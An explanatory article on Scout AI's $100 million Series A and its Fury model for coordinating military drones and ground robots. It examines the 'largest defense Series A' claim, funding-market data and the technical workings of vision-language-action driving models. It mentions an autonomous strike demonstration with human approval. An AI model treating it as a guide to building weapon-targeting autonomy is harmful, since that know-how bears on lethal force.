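# Scout AI's $100 Million Series A and Fury, Its AI Model for Unmanned Warfare

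## What is Scout AI, and what did it announce in April 2026?

Scout AI is a startup in Sunnyvale, California, that develops artificial intelligence for military robots and drones. Its main product is Fury, an AI model for turning a commander's orders into coordinated action by many uncrewed vehicles. On 29 April 2026, the company announced that it had raised $100 million in a Series A financing round led by the venture capital firms Align Ventures and Draper Associates. Scout AI (2026) described the round as the largest defense-technology Series A in US history.

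Scout AI's Fury is a different product from the YFQ-44A Fury, an uncrewed combat aircraft made by the defense company Anduril. The aircraft has flown alongside F-35 fighters, as Newdick reported in *Anduril’s YFQ-44A Fury CCA Has Flown Alongside F-35s* (2026).

A startup usually sells shares to outside investors in several rounds. The first is the seed round, when the company may have little more than a team and a prototype, and the Series A is normally the first large sale after that. Most of the buyers are venture capital funds, which accept that many of their companies will fail because a few may grow enormously. A lead investor typically negotiates the price and terms, and the others join on the same terms. Scout AI called its round oversubscribed, meaning that investors offered more money than the company had set out to raise. The announcement doesn't give a valuation (the price the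 round put on the whole company) or the amount each investor contributed, so readers can't work out from it what share of Scout AI the $100 million bought.

Collin Otis, Scout AI's co-founder and chief technology officer, said in the announcement that the money would go into scaling up the company's AI and its "multi-agent collaboration", the ability of several AI-run machines to work on one mission. The company also wanted to use it to hire more engineers, according to Defense Daily's *Unmanned Warfare Frontier Model Developer Scout AI Raises $100 Million*. Scout AI did not say how it would divide the money between the technology and hiring.

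The deal is reasonably well attested. Draper Associates published a note about it, and Cooley, the law firm that advised Align, gave the same amount, lead investors and list of other investors in *Align Ventures Invests in Scout AI's Oversubscribed $100 Million Series A* (2026). All of these sources are parties to the transaction or their lawyers, which is normal for a private company, since it does not have to publish audited accounts.

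### The investors

Align Ventures, the lead investor, is a fund that invests in technology and consumer brands. Before Scout AI existed, it backed Figure, a maker of humanoid robots, in a $675 million round in February 2024, and it invested again in September 2025. Scout AI's founder and chief executive, Colby Adcock, was on Figure's board when Scout AI came out of stealth in 2025.

Draper Associates is the firm of Tim Draper, a Silicon Valley investor whose early investments include Tesla, SpaceX and Skype. The firm justified the deal by arguing that software will decide the next decade of defense more than the number of machines will. Draper Associates (2026) described Fury "less as a better drone" and more as a brain for thousands of them. These statements explain why the firm invested, but they come from an investor and are not evidence that Fury works.

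The best-known of the other participants is Booz Allen Ventures, the investment arm of Booz Allen Hamilton, a large US government contractor with revenue of $11.22 billion in its 2026 fiscal year, according to AP's *Booz Allen* (2026). A corporate venture arm invests its parent's money and usually wants something besides a financial return, such as early access to technology that the parent can sell or build on. When it first invested in Scout AI, Booz Allen (2025) spoke of modernizing the military's existing robots as well as building new ones, and said Fury showed promise where communications are poor. Scout AI was the arm's fourteenth investment, from what was then a $100 million fund. Three months later Booz Allen (2025) tripled the commitment to $300 million and said it expected to make 20 to 25 new investments over five years.

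Booz Allen's stake gives Scout AI a shareholder that knows its main customer, the military, well, but an investment by a contractor is not a military purchase. Booz Allen has also invested in Shield AI, another developer of autonomy software. That investment, made shortly before Scout AI's seed deal, was Booz Allen's largest strategic investment at the time.

Four of the remaining investors had also invested in the seed round: Sigmas Group, Evolution VC Partners, BVVC and Decisive Point. Vaughn Capital Partners, Neman Ventures, Disruptive Founders Fund and Heraclitus Capital Management were new. Including Booz Allen and both leads, seven of the eleven Series A investors were returning. Investors who had watched the company from the inside for a year chose to put in more money, which counts in its favor. But the round had no new outside lead to provide an independent check on the price.

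### The founders and the first round

Before Scout AI, Adcock was an executive in technology private equity. Otis was head of data science and chief of staff at Uber ATG, the ride-hailing company's self-driving unit, and later a founding engineer at Kodiak Robotics, a developer of self-driving trucks, where he became director of autonomy and AI. He had also sold a startup to the retailer Target and built autonomy systems for both commercial and military vehicles. These details come from Scout AI's first press release (2025).

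Sources disagree about when they began. The 2025 release has August 2024. Washington Technology's *Scout AI fetches $100M in Series A capital* has the summer of 2024, which fits. But the April 2026 announcement put the founding "18 months ago", or around October 2024, while Defense Daily's *Autonomous Technology Company Scout AI Exits Stealth With $15 Million Seed Round* described a "year-old startup" in April 2025, which would push the start back to the spring of 2024. August 2024 is the most specific date and the one the company gave closest to the event, so it is probably right, and the other two look like loose rounding. (The trade press also wavered over the Series A: Washington Technology had it announced on a Thursday, but 29 April 2026 was a Wednesday.)

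Scout AI worked out of public view until 16 April 2025, when it announced a $15 million seed round led by Align Ventures and Booz Allen Ventures, with smaller investments from Draper Associates and a dozen others. It also introduced Fury to the public and said that the Department of Defense had selected the company for two contracts. It showed two prototypes, a ground vehicle called G01 and a drone called A01, which it said were already running on Fury at a proving ground in the Santa Cruz Mountains. The Series A, a little over a year later, brought the company's total announced funding to $115 million.

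### Remote control, scripts and autonomy

The easiest way to understand what the investors are paying for is to compare it with older ways of running a robot. Suppose a ground vehicle has to carry ammunition along a forest track to a platoon.

Under remote control, a person steers the vehicle while watching its camera feed on a screen. The operator makes all the judgments, so the machine can be simple. But each vehicle occupies one operator for the whole trip. It also needs a working radio link, so an enemy can strand it by jamming the signal.

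With scripted automation, no person steers the vehicle. Engineers program its behavior in advance, for example with a list of GPS points to pass through and a rule to stop when something blocks the way. This works as long as conditions in the forest match what the engineers planned for. If a tree has fallen across the track and no rule covers going around it, the vehicle stops and waits for help.

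An autonomous vehicle receives a destination and uses its sensors to work out how to get there. It might leave the track to get around a tree that nobody planned for, then rejoin the track further on. This appeals to armies because one soldier can direct several machines if they need goals instead of steering, and the machines can carry on for a time if the radio fails. *Our Mission*, on Scout AI's website, describes this as a move from a "one-to-one" relation between soldier and robot to a "one-to-many" one.

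Real systems mix these approaches. A drone can follow a script between two points and hand over to a pilot for the landing. Autonomy can also vary by task, so a vehicle that picks its own path may still need a person's approval before it fires a weapon. Scout AI uses the term "autonomous" loosely. In April 2026 it said it had publicly demonstrated a "fully autonomous" strike mission, but in its release on the demonstration two months earlier, Scout AI (2026) described a commander who approves the plan before anything moves and an operator who supervises throughout.

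Fury is supposed to supply the judgment that a script lacks. It is a foundation model, a large AI model trained on broad data and then adapted to many tasks, like the language models behind chatbots. Fury belongs to a newer branch, vision-language-action models, which take in video of a robot's surroundings and a written instruction and output commands for the robot, as Flaherty explains in *Swarm control*. The developers train the model on many examples of driving instead of writing a rule for the fallen tree, and hope that it can handle a tree it has never encountered. Testing would show how well it does, but the funding announcement contains no test results.

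In the military, command and control (C2) means the people, procedures and software through which a commander directs forces. A C2 system might show every unit's position on a map and send them orders. An orchestrator sits between that system and the machines. It takes a mission, such as finding a vehicle somewhere in a valley, splits it into tasks, assigns each to a suitable drone or ground robot, and changes the plan when a machine finds something or breaks down.

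### The company in April 2026

Scout AI's orchestrator is called Ox. The company's list of achievements describes it only as a "C2-based autonomous vehicle orchestrator", and Draper Associates describes it only as an orchestration layer. In February 2026 Scout AI had presented the Fury Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator, which, judging by the descriptions, does much the same job. The two may be one product under different names, but neither the February release nor the April one connects them. The company has also broadened its use of "Fury". In 2025 the name meant the model that drives a single robot, but by 2026 it covered both the model and the coordinating software.

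Scout AI also said it had 34 employees and had booked $11 million in contracts in its first year with the Department of War, the name the US Department of Defense has used since September 2025. Bookings are the value of signed contracts, which the customer may pay out over a long period, so they are not the same as income. The new investment was about nine times the amount booked, and nearly $3 million per employee. Investors at this stage pay for what they think a company will become, so the size of the round is little evidence of how much the military had wanted the product so far.

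### Leaving the vehicles to others

In its April 2026 announcement, Scout AI said it would build only the AI "brain" and put it into machines that other companies make. It contrasted this approach with that of the "primes", the big established contractors that hold the main contracts for weapons programs, and the "neo-primes", the newer technology companies trying to replace them. Scout AI said both groups concentrate on manufacturing and integration.

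Scout AI settled on selling software, but it seems to have started with plans to make vehicles as well. In Booz Allen's statement of April 2025, Adcock spoke of giving the US military "robotic mass" through AI and "cost-effective, high-rate manufactured hardware". That week, Defense One's *Robot maker emerges from stealth with $15M in seed capital* treated Scout AI as a vehicle manufacturer as well as a software company, and reported that it would spend some of the seed money on expanding its manufacturing capacity. The company's own release from the same day offered Fury to other robot makers as software that could run on as little as one off-the-shelf camera and a low-power chip.

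In its Army work, Scout AI supplies the AI model and other companies handle the vehicles. On a ground-vehicle autonomy contract that Scout AI announced in August 2025, Textron Systems, an established defense manufacturer, leads vehicle integration while Scout AI provides Fury (ASDNews, *Scout AI Awarded Army UxS Autonomy Contract*, 2025). For an Army technology competition, Scout AI ran Fury on a ground vehicle from Hendrick Motorsports, a company better known for stock-car racing.

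The choice makes sense for a company of 34 people. It requires no factory, and Fury could in principle run on any vehicle that another firm sells to the military. It also fits the founders' view, stated on their website, that robots are rare on the battlefield because they lack intelligence, not because the hardware is lacking. But Scout AI depends on vehicle makers to open their machines to outside software, and some of those makers would rather sell their own autonomy systems. Fury also has to work on vehicles that Scout AI did not design, with different sensors, brakes and controls. The company says its orchestrator handles this by reading each vehicle's documentation and writing commands in the format that vehicle accepts, without changing the maker's control software.

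## Was it the largest defense-technology Series A in US history?

Scout AI's claim holds up only under narrow definitions. No earlier US round seems to have been larger if a defense-technology company must work mainly for the military and a Series A includes only money from selling shares. But Castelion, a missile maker, had announced $100 million in financing, including a loan, fifteen months earlier. And if space companies count, Sierra Space's $1.4 billion round in 2021 was larger.

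Scout AI made this claim itself, and GovConWire's *Scout AI Raises $100M in Series A Funding Round* attributed it to the company. Startups can raise money without announcing it, so press releases can't rule out a larger round. The table lists the announced rounds most relevant to the claim.

| Company | Date | Amount announced | Debt included | Main business |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sierra Space | November 2021 | $1.4 billion | None known | Commercial spaceflight |
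| Castelion | January 2025 | $100 million | $30 million | Hypersonic missiles |
| Scout AI | April 2026 | $100 million | None known | AI for military robots and drones |
| Havoc | May 2026 | $100 million | None known | Autonomy for uncrewed boats and other vehicles |
| Dominion Dynamics (Canada) | July 2026 | CA$139 million | None known | Drones and Arctic command software |

### Castelion's loan

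Castelion (2025) announced a "$100M capital raise" on 29 January 2025, partly to fund a demonstration of its first hypersonic weapon, a missile that flies at more than five times the speed of sound. Lightspeed Venture Partners and other investors bought $70 million of shares, and Silicon Valley Bank lent the other $30 million as venture debt. Castelion's press release put the combined $100 million in its headline, so readers could easily mistake the whole amount for the Series A.

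A Series A is a sale of shares, so money that a company borrows and must repay with interest shouldn't count toward it. By that measure, Scout AI's Series A was larger, at $100 million against Castelion's $70 million. Cooley described all of Scout AI's $100 million as Series A financing, and there is no sign that any of it was a loan. If the record instead counts all the money a company announces with its Series A, Scout AI and Castelion tied at $100 million.

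Defense startups often combine equity with other financing in one headline figure, so ranking rounds by headline figures alone will put some in the wrong order. Castelion combined them again in August 2026 in a "$1 billion" Series C made up of $800 million in equity and a $250 million credit line, according to Orrick's *Castelion Raises $1B Series C to Scale Production of Low-Cost Hypersonic Weapons* (2026).

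### Havoc and the label "Series A"

Havoc (2026) announced a $100 million Series A on 12 May 2026, thirteen days after Scout AI announced its own. Scout AI could call its round the largest when it was announced, but Havoc's round then tied the record.

It is less clear whether Havoc's round was a Series A in the usual sense. The name comes from the class of shares that investors buy, and companies can use it fairly freely. Havoc, then called HavocAI, had already raised $85 million in October 2025, which brought its total to nearly $100 million. Salestools' *HavocAI raises $85M Series B at $500M valuation* (2025) lists that money as a Series B, which would mean Havoc's Series B came before its Series A. The site is a weak source and may have guessed. Still, if rounds are classified by a company's stage instead of their label, the $85 million would count as Havoc's first large sale of shares.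 Scout AI, which had raised only $15 million before its Series A, would then rank ahead of Havoc as well.

### Sierra Space and the meaning of "defense technology"

On 19 November 2021, Sierra Space (2021) announced a $1.4 billion Series A that valued the company at $4.5 billion. It was the company's first capital raise, although it already had 1,100 employees and traced its spaceflight work back more than 30 years. The money was for the Dream Chaser, a reusable spaceplane. NASA had hired the company to use it to carry cargo to the International Space Station, under a contract worth several billion dollars according to General Atlantic's *Sierra Space Secures Record $1.4 Billion Series A Growth Investment*.

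Sierra Space called itself a commercial space company, but it also ranked the round among the largest ever in "aerospace and defense". PitchBook, which tracks private investment, includes satellites and launch vehicles in its defense-technology category, so Sierra Space could well qualify as defense technology. But PitchBook's *2026 Vertical Snapshot* (2026) removed Anduril from its space figures because Anduril is primarily a defense company. If companies are classified by their main business, Sierra Space in 2021 was a space company that worked for NASA, and Scout AI's claim holds. That seems the more natural meaning of "defense technology", though Scout AI's announcement would have been more accurate if it had stated that definition.

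No US defense company seems to have announced a larger Series A between April and the end of November 2026. Singularity, an air-defense startup, raised $80 million, according to Axios' *Air-defense startup Singularity secures $80 million*. Allen Control Systems, which makes autonomous gun turrets, raised $200 million in June, but Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that as a Series B. The closest rival was a Canadian round, which Dina (2026), in *Dominion Dynamics raises CA$139M for Arctic defence tech*, described as the largest Series A in Canadian defense history. It was worth about US$100 million, so depending on the exchange rate, Scout AI's round may be the largest only among US companies.

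### The round in its market

A $100 million round was no longer unusual in 2026. US companies of all kinds raised $412.7 billion in venture capital in the first half of the year, and Axios (2026) reported that over 81% of it went into deals of $100 million or more. Within defense, Anduril raised $5 billion in its Series H at a $61 billion valuation, according to Fortune (2026). Shield AI raised $2 billion in March 2026, made up of a $1.5 billion Series G and $500 million in separate preferred equity, according to Bloomberg's *Defense Startup Shield AI Nabs $2 Billion at $12.7 Billion Value* (2026). Overland AI, which makes self-driving systems for military ground vehicles, had also raised $100 million in February, as Bloomberg's *Overland AI Raises $100 Million to Help Boost Military Robot Use* (2026) reported, but that was the largest of its several rounds.

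The sum was still large for a company less than two years old. Scout AI raised more than four times the median early-stage defense deal in the first half of 2025, which PitchBook's *Vertical Snapshot* (Javaheri, 2025) put at $22.3 million.

Estimates of how much money is going into the sector vary widely. PitchBook counted $19.8 billion across 262 deals in the first quarter of 2026, a record at the time, according to Garfinkle (2026), in *The defense tech boom has become a bubble*. Crunchbase, another data firm, counted only $14.6 billion for the first five months, as Tech Times' *Defense Tech Funding Smashes Records* (2026) reported. So Crunchbase found less money in five months than PitchBook found in three. The gap for 2025 was wider still:

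| Data firm | Defense-technology funding in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Crunchbase | $9.6 billion |
| S&P Global | $29 billion |
| PitchBook | $49.9 billion |

The S&P Global figure comes from Struta (2026) and the PitchBook figure from Javaheri (2026), in *Defense Tech VC Trends*.

Most of the difference probably comes from how each firm defines defense technology. PitchBook's category includes semiconductors, biotechnology, energy storage, quantum computing and space, because the military might use any of them. PitchBook counted $54.8 billion of investment in the twelve months to June 2025. Only $564 million of it, about 1%, went to its "defense-specific" segment, which covers missiles, hypersonics and directed-energy weapons. Autonomous systems, the segment closest to Scout AI's business, received $10.5 billion. PitchBook even counted a $1.5 billion round for Lambda, which rents out computing power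 for AI.

The record claim also depends on how "defense technology" is defined. It would probably fail under PitchBook's broad definition, because Scout AI's round would have to be larger than the Series A of every chip, energy and space company that PitchBook includes. That definition also produces the largest figures for the boom, so anyone who cites those figures together with the record is using "defense technology" in two senses.

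PitchBook also revises its figures. In August 2025 its figure for the first quarter of that year was $9.3 billion, but by July 2026 Garfinkle cited about $17 billion for the same quarter. PitchBook may have learned of more deals or moved companies between categories. Either way, growth rates calculated from figures in different reports are unreliable.

Even so, the rise is too steep for revisions to explain. Investors put $37.9 billion into 269 deals in the third quarter of 2026, according to PitchBook figures cited in *Defense tech VC hit a record $37.9 billion last quarter* (Garfinkle, 2026). That was 117.5% more than in the second quarter, when Scout AI raised its money, which implies a second-quarter total of about $17.4 billion. The first three quarters add up to about $75 billion, about 50% more than in all of 2025. A few companies account for much of the total. On Crunchbase's narrower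 count, the Anduril and Shield AI rounds alone would make up nearly half of the money from the first five months.

### The price of Scout AI

Scout AI has not disclosed its valuation, but it was probably well above the median for early-stage defense companies. In PitchBook's data for the first half of 2025, that median was $113.3 million before new investment. At that valuation, $100 million would have bought almost half of Scout AI, and founders rarely give up that much in a Series A.

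Singularity's investors paid $80 million at a valuation of $400 million, which gave them a fifth of the company if that valuation includes the new money. If Scout AI's investors also received a fifth for their $100 million, they valued the company at $500 million. This is only an illustration, and a 10% stake would imply a valuation of $1 billion.

At $500 million, Scout AI would have been valued at about 45 times the $11 million in contracts it had booked. Garfinkle reported in July 2026 that early-stage defense startups were selling for between 17 and 50 times revenue, so Scout AI would fall near the top of that range. But this comparison understates its price relative to revenue, because bookings are not yet revenue. Shield AI, which has been selling to the military for much longer, was worth about 24 times the $540 million in revenue it projected for 2026, based on figures in *Defense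 startup Shield AI is projecting more than $540 million in revenue* (Mathews, 2026).

Scout AI's round also looks large for a company with 34 employees. Singularity, whose weapons were still in development, had at least 65 employees, so it raised at most $1.2 million per employee. Scout AI raised more than twice as much per employee. A company that trains AI models needs money for computing as well as salaries, which may explain some of the difference. The investors were mostly paying for the chance that Fury becomes standard software on other companies' machines.

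### Is the sector overfunded?

Some of the sharpest warnings come from Anduril, the sector's most successful startup. Its chief executive, Brian Schimpf, said in June 2026 that there was "a bit of a bubble". He argued that in any fashionable market about 90% of the returns go to the top two companies, and that the others, when they accept very high valuations, take on growth targets they can't meet.

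Trae Stephens, an Anduril co-founder and a partner at the venture firm Founders Fund, blames an oversupply of money. He argues that too many funds are competing for the same deals, and the easiest way to win one is to offer a higher price. Stephens told Fortune (2026) that mid-stage defense startups sell for 50, 100 or even 200 times revenue, while the defense industry overall trades at 2 to 2.5 times. A startup can then spend millions of dollars a month without ever winning a production contract. When it next needs money, it may have to sell shares at a lower price than before (a "down round"). Stephens thinks many founders will refuse to sell the company at a discount and will keep running it until it fails. Both men have an interest here, since Anduril would gain from having rivals with less money. But that doesn't make Stephens's reasoning wrong, and most respondents to a survey for 2026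 by the venture firm Venrock also considered defense valuations frothy.

Other investors worry about who is funding defense companies. Mina Faltas of Washington Harbour Partners said in November 2026 that the market resembled 2021, with money coming from people with no defense expertise. Aidan Madigan-Curtis of Eclipse, another venture firm, complained of "tourist investors" who care more about who joined the last round than about what a company can do. The criticism only partly applies to Scout AI, because both of its lead investors were already shareholders.

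The optimists reply that the military market has changed. Aaron Jacobson of the venture firm NEA pointed out that investors used to doubt whether a startup could break into defense, and that Palantir and Anduril have shown it can. Daniel Rudnicki Schlumberger, a JPMorgan executive, went further in BeInCrypto's *Wars Have Driven $12.3 Billion in VC Investment Into This Sector*, calling the current change in how countries fight wars arguably the most important ever. If that is right, today's revenue is a poor guide to what these companies are worth, because most of the spending is still to come. JPMorgan also invests in the sector and co-led Shield AI's round with Advent International.

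Ali Javaheri, who writes PitchBook's defense reports, thinks it is too early to call the market a bubble. Javaheri argued that people who do are assuming the Pentagon will keep buying as slowly as it used to, when it is trying to speed up. But Javaheri also named battlefield AI and drones as the categories that look most saturated, and Scout AI works on both. Faster purchasing would help the sector as a whole, but it would not make room for every company in a crowded category. Even Shield AI, with its far larger revenue, had not yet secured a program of record, the dedicated line in the Pentagon's budget that usually marks a lasting purchase.

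## How does Fury turn camera images and words into driving?

Scout AI describes the part of Fury that drives a vehicle as a vision-language-action (VLA) model, which turns camera images and an instruction into commands such as a steering angle and a speed. The company has published little about Fury's design, so research on similar models is the best guide to how it probably works.

### From a camera image to a steering command

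Suppose a soldier tells a ground vehicle to follow a forest track and turn left after the fallen tree. Software first splits the instruction into tokens, which are words or parts of words that a language model represents as lists of numbers. Software also has to turn the camera image into tokens.

A vision encoder divides the image into small squares and computes a list of numbers for each one that reflects what it contains, such as bark, mud or sky. A projection module converts these lists into the format that the language model uses for words. *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes this structure in OpenVLA, an open-source model for robot arms. OpenVLA's language model, Llama 2, has 7 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts).

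The language model processes the image and the instruction together, so it can connect the words "fallen tree" with the trunk lying across the track. It learned to do this when its developers trained it on a vast number of pictures and texts. This pretraining is the main attraction of the approach, because the robot's developers can start with a model that already recognizes trees and only have to teach it to drive around them.

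An output stage then turns the result into an action. In OpenVLA, an action consists of seven numbers: three for moving the robot's hand, three for rotating it and one for opening or closing the gripper. A ground vehicle can be controlled with two, for steering and speed. *FastRoverVLA* (Zhao, Guan and colleagues, 2026) uses a vision-language model to plan off-road driving as a short list of speeds and curvatures, which measure how sharply the path bends. At 5 meters per second and a curvature of 0.1 per meter (a circle with a radius of 10 meters), a vehicle turns by about 14 degrees in half a second. Software adds up these small movements to get a path for the next three seconds. A conventional controller could then work the steering and throttle to follow that path.

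### Learning from human drivers

Developers make training examples by recording a person at the controls. Each example contains an image *o*, an instruction *l* and the action *a* that the driver took. The model assigns a probability to every possible action, and training adjusts the parameters so that the driver's action becomes more probable. The usual measure of error, or loss, is the negative logarithm of that probability:

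loss = −log p(*a* | *o*, *l*)

Here p(*a* | *o*, *l*) is the probability the model assigns to the driver's action, given the image and the instruction. If that probability is 50%, the loss is 0.69. At 1% the loss is 4.6, and at 100% it is zero. Training repeats the calculation over the whole dataset many times and changes the parameters slightly each time to lower the average loss.

Chatbots learn to predict the next word with the same formula, so robot developers can reuse existing software for training language models. In *OpenVLA* (2024), Kim, Pertsch and colleagues counted only the action tokens toward the loss, so the model was not trained to predict the instruction.

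A well-known weakness of learning by imitation is that small errors can build up. If the vehicle drifts slightly from the path a person would take, its camera records scenes that are rare in the training data, so the next command is more likely to be wrong. The loss also measures only how closely the model matches the driver, not whether the vehicle arrives. Developers can add recordings of people recovering from mistakes, or use reinforcement learning, in which the model tries actions and receives a score for the outcome.

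### Steering as tokens or as continuous numbers

Language models output tokens, but a steering wheel can turn to any angle. The simplest solution is to treat each action as a word, so developers divide the range of each control into 256 steps and give each step its own token. If the steering covers 60 degrees in total, each step is about 0.23 degrees, and the nearest step is never more than about 0.12 degrees from the angle the driver chose. That should be precise enough for most driving.

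OpenVLA follows a recipe from RT-2, an earlier model from Google DeepMind. The 256 steps divide the range between the 1st and 99th percentiles of the movements in the training data, according to *What Can RL Bring to VLA Generalization?* (2025). This stops a few extreme movements from making every step coarser, but the model can't output those movements, which in a vehicle might include an emergency swerve. Llama 2 had room for only 100 new tokens, so Kim and colleagues overwrote its 256 least-used tokens.

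Tokens work well when there are several options to choose from. If half the drivers in the training data passed a tree on the left and half on the right, the model can give both options a high probability and then pick one. But they are slow, because a standard language model produces tokens one at a time and a plan covering several moments needs many of them. *SA-VLA* (2026) also criticizes evenly spaced steps as too coarse.

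Researchers have found ways to reduce the delay. A method called FAST compresses a sequence of actions with the same transform that JPEG uses for images, then merges common patterns into single tokens. The robot model π0-FAST uses it with a vocabulary of 2,048 action tokens, according to *SCALE* (2026). The model in *Discrete Diffusion VLA* (2025) instead fills in all the tokens of a sequence in parallel, then revises those with the lowest confidence scores.

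The main alternative is to output continuous numbers. Developers attach a smaller network, called an action expert, that uses the language model's internal calculations to produce the action. Many action experts learn by flow matching. For each training example, software draws random noise *ε* and mixes it with the driver's action *a*:

*x* = (1 − *t*)*ε* + *ta*

*x* is pure noise when *t* is 0 and the driver's action when *t* is 1. The network receives *x*, *t*, the image and the instruction, and learns to predict *a* − *ε*, the direction from the noise to the action. The loss is the squared difference between the predicted and true directions, and it replaces the log-probability above. To drive, the network starts from fresh noise and takes several small steps in the direction it predicts. π0, a 2024 model from the startup Physical Intelligence, takes about ten steps.

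The noise lets the network pick one of several good options. A simpler network that outputs a single best guess tends to average its examples, so it might steer straight into a tree that some drivers had passed on the left and others on the right. With flow matching, different random starting points can lead to different sides of the tree.

Some evidence from off-road driving suggests that the choice of output matters. *VLA-R* (Seong, Moon and colleagues, 2025) compared several methods on a small wheeled robot with one forward camera, using about two hours of human driving for training. In dense woodland absent from the training data, two networks that output continuous numbers avoided 62% and 71% of collisions. A network that chose from a fixed set of short paths avoided 88%. The paper's own method, which looks for the short path that best matches the scene, avoided 93%. But the continuous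 networks met only 13 and 17 obstacles, and neither used flow matching, so this doesn't settle which of the two main methods is better for driving.

### Why small models run on the vehicle

If a model produces five commands a second, a vehicle moving at 10 meters per second (about 22 mph) travels 2 meters between commands. When a ditch comes into view just after the camera takes an image, the vehicle covers those 2 meters before the model receives an image of the ditch. It then travels farther while the model computes a response.

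Larger models generally take longer to run. Zhao and colleagues timed four vision-language models on an Nvidia RTX 4090, a powerful desktop graphics card. The fastest had 2 billion parameters and took 0.36 to 0.44 seconds to produce a plan, during which the vehicle would travel 3.6 to 4.4 meters. MiniCPM-V 2.6, with about 8 billion parameters, took 1.3 to 1.4 seconds, during which the vehicle would travel 13 to 14 meters. Other factors also matter, since a model with 3 billion parameters took more than three seconds.

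Memory also limits the size of the model a vehicle can carry. At the common precision of 16 bits per parameter, a model with 100 billion parameters occupies about 200 gigabytes, far more than a computer on a small drone can hold. Such a model would have to run elsewhere and send its commands by radio, which would add delay, and an enemy could cut off the commands by jamming the link. It makes more sense to put a small model on the vehicle for steering and use a large one for slower decisions, such as dividing a mission among several machines.

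A vehicle can also reuse a plan instead of running the large model at every update. FastRoverVLA stores a plan and keeps adjusting the remaining commands to the vehicle's measured speed and turning. With the 2-billion-parameter model, it generated a new plan at only 5% to 6% of updates, which cut the average computing time to about 21 milliseconds per update. Its predictions of the vehicle's position three seconds ahead also became 18% more accurate on one off-road dataset and 37% more accurate on another.

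The drawback of this saving is that FastRoverVLA can go as many as 32 updates without using a new image, so if a person stepped onto the track, the path wouldn't change until the next plan. The tests could not reveal this danger because they replayed recorded drives, and the software never controlled a vehicle.

### From robot arms to off-road driving

Google DeepMind pioneered VLA models with RT-2 in 2023, and OpenVLA gave outside researchers one they could modify in 2024. Both used action tokens to control robot arms. π0 then popularized flow matching, and by 2025 researchers were combining models in layers. *A Survey on Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) describes a system called Hi Robot, in which one model picks the next subtask and expresses it in words, and a version of π0 carries it out. Scout AI says Fury divides the work in a similar way.

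Driving models developed alongside models for robot arms. EMMA (2024), AutoVLA and SimLingo (both 2025), and ReCogDrive (2026) use vision-language models to plan driving on roads. *Visual Prompt Based Reasoning for Offroad Mapping using Multimodal LLMs* (2026) argues that VLA models suit off-road driving because they can reason about ambiguous surroundings and adapt to unfamiliar ones, though most work on VLA models so far has concerned robots that handle objects.

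In November 2026, Zhao and colleagues tested several of these models on RELLIS-3D, a collection of off-road recordings. They compared each model's predicted position after three seconds with where the vehicle actually went:

| Model | Developed for | Average error after 3 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| FastRoverVLA | Off-road driving | 0.53 m |
| OFF-EMMA | Off-road driving | 0.81 m |
| ReCogDrive | Roads | 1.37 m |
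| AutoVLA | Roads | 3.09 m |
| SimLingo | Roads | 14.07 m |

The road models were at a disadvantage because the researchers had to adapt their inputs and extend some of their predictions to three seconds. Even so, success on roads clearly doesn't guarantee success on rough ground. Three planners based on general-purpose models also struggled, with reported failure rates of 56% to 83% in *Advancing Off-Road Autonomous Driving* (Min, Mei and colleagues, 2025).

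A low error in such a test doesn't show that a model can interpret terrain. When Zhao and colleagues replaced the camera images with plain gray ones, the average error of fresh plans on RELLIS-3D was 0.82 meters, compared with 0.83 with real images. A method that used only the vehicle's recent motion did slightly better than the full FastRoverVLA system. Real images reduced the error by 6.9% in 14 cases where the vehicle was turning, but not in a similar group from a second dataset. Vehicles mostly keep doing what they were doing a moment ago, so recent motion is probably enough to predict most three-second stretches. A test of Fury's driving would need many situations in which the vehicle has to react to something in view.

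### Learned and modular driving

The traditional alternative to a VLA model is a modular system, which splits driving into separate programs. Many of these systems use lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses. One program turns the measurements into a three-dimensional map of the ground. Another marks each patch of ground as easy, difficult or impassable, using rules that engineers have written, such as a ban on slopes steeper than 25 degrees. A planner then searches for the easiest route across the map, and a controller drives the vehicle along it.

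This makes errors easier to trace. If the vehicle drives into a ditch, engineers can check whether the ditch was missing from the map or the planner failed to avoid it. They can also set firm limits on speed and slope. Lidar measures distance directly and works in the dark, whereas a model with a single camera has to estimate distance from the image.

But tall grass and a low wall may have nearly the same shape in a lidar map, even though a truck can drive through only the grass. Engineers can add a rule for grass and another for bushes, but every new environment brings more exceptions.

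8VC's *Boris Sofman (Bedrock Robotics) & Malhar Patel (Applied Intuition) Fireside Chat* describes this problem in driverless cars. An older, more heavily engineered system covered up to about 100 square miles of the Phoenix suburbs and was safer than human drivers by a good margin. But it was brittle, and fixing one problem often caused another. In this account, the complicated streets of San Francisco required a system that learned from human drivers. The Phoenix service is good evidence for both approaches, because careful engineering produced safe driving in a limited area but was hard to extend to new places.

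A learned system can use context that is hard to put into rules, such as tire tracks through grass. It can also follow instructions in words. Cameras also suit military vehicles because they are passive, while lidar emits laser light that an enemy with the right sensor can detect. But engineers can't easily find out why a learned model made a mistake, and retraining it to fix one behavior may change others.

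The two approaches overlap in practice. Even the Phoenix system used machine learning to recognize objects. Off-road researchers have trained models to estimate how hard each patch of ground is to cross and passed the estimates to a conventional planner. These models, too, can fail on terrain that their training data did not cover. Pretraining on web images may reduce this problem for VLA models, but those images include few examples of how a military truck behaves in deep mud.

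### What Scout AI has disclosed about Fury

In August 2025, Scout AI described Fury as a "fully learned, camera-only autonomy system", according to ASDNews. This suggests that trained models handle every step from image to driving command. Adcock said Fury followed the "end-to-end" approach behind the most widely deployed autonomy systems, presumably a reference to Tesla.

Fury's single camera can be ordinary or thermal, according to Scout AI's *Multi-Domain Embodied AI*, which appears to be an early version of the company's website. A thermal camera would let a vehicle drive at night without lidar or headlights.

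In September 2025, after the G01 and A01 prototypes, the company put Fury on NOMAD, a light ground vehicle from Hendrick Motorsports Technical Solutions that can follow a soldier at a distance or drive out of the operator's sight. Scout AI (2025) said that NOMAD used its fastest model yet, and that the new computing hardware was "more than 90% smaller" than earlier versions and used much less power. The company gave no dimensions, power consumption or response times to check these claims against.

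More is public about the training data because two companies that sell software to Scout AI advertise its use of their products. Nominal's *Mission Brief* describes field tests in which operators speak into a microphone, and software transcribes their words and matches them to the video and vehicle measurements from the same moment. Typical notes are "Steep Terrain ahead" and "Reverse into a K-turn". Engineers later correct the timing and add detail. For example, they might specify that the obstacle in "Obstacle detected" was a pedestrian crossing unexpectedly. Operators can add what they were thinking, and annotators criticize Fury's driving for use in further training. The resulting data combines the images, words and actions that a VLA model needs.

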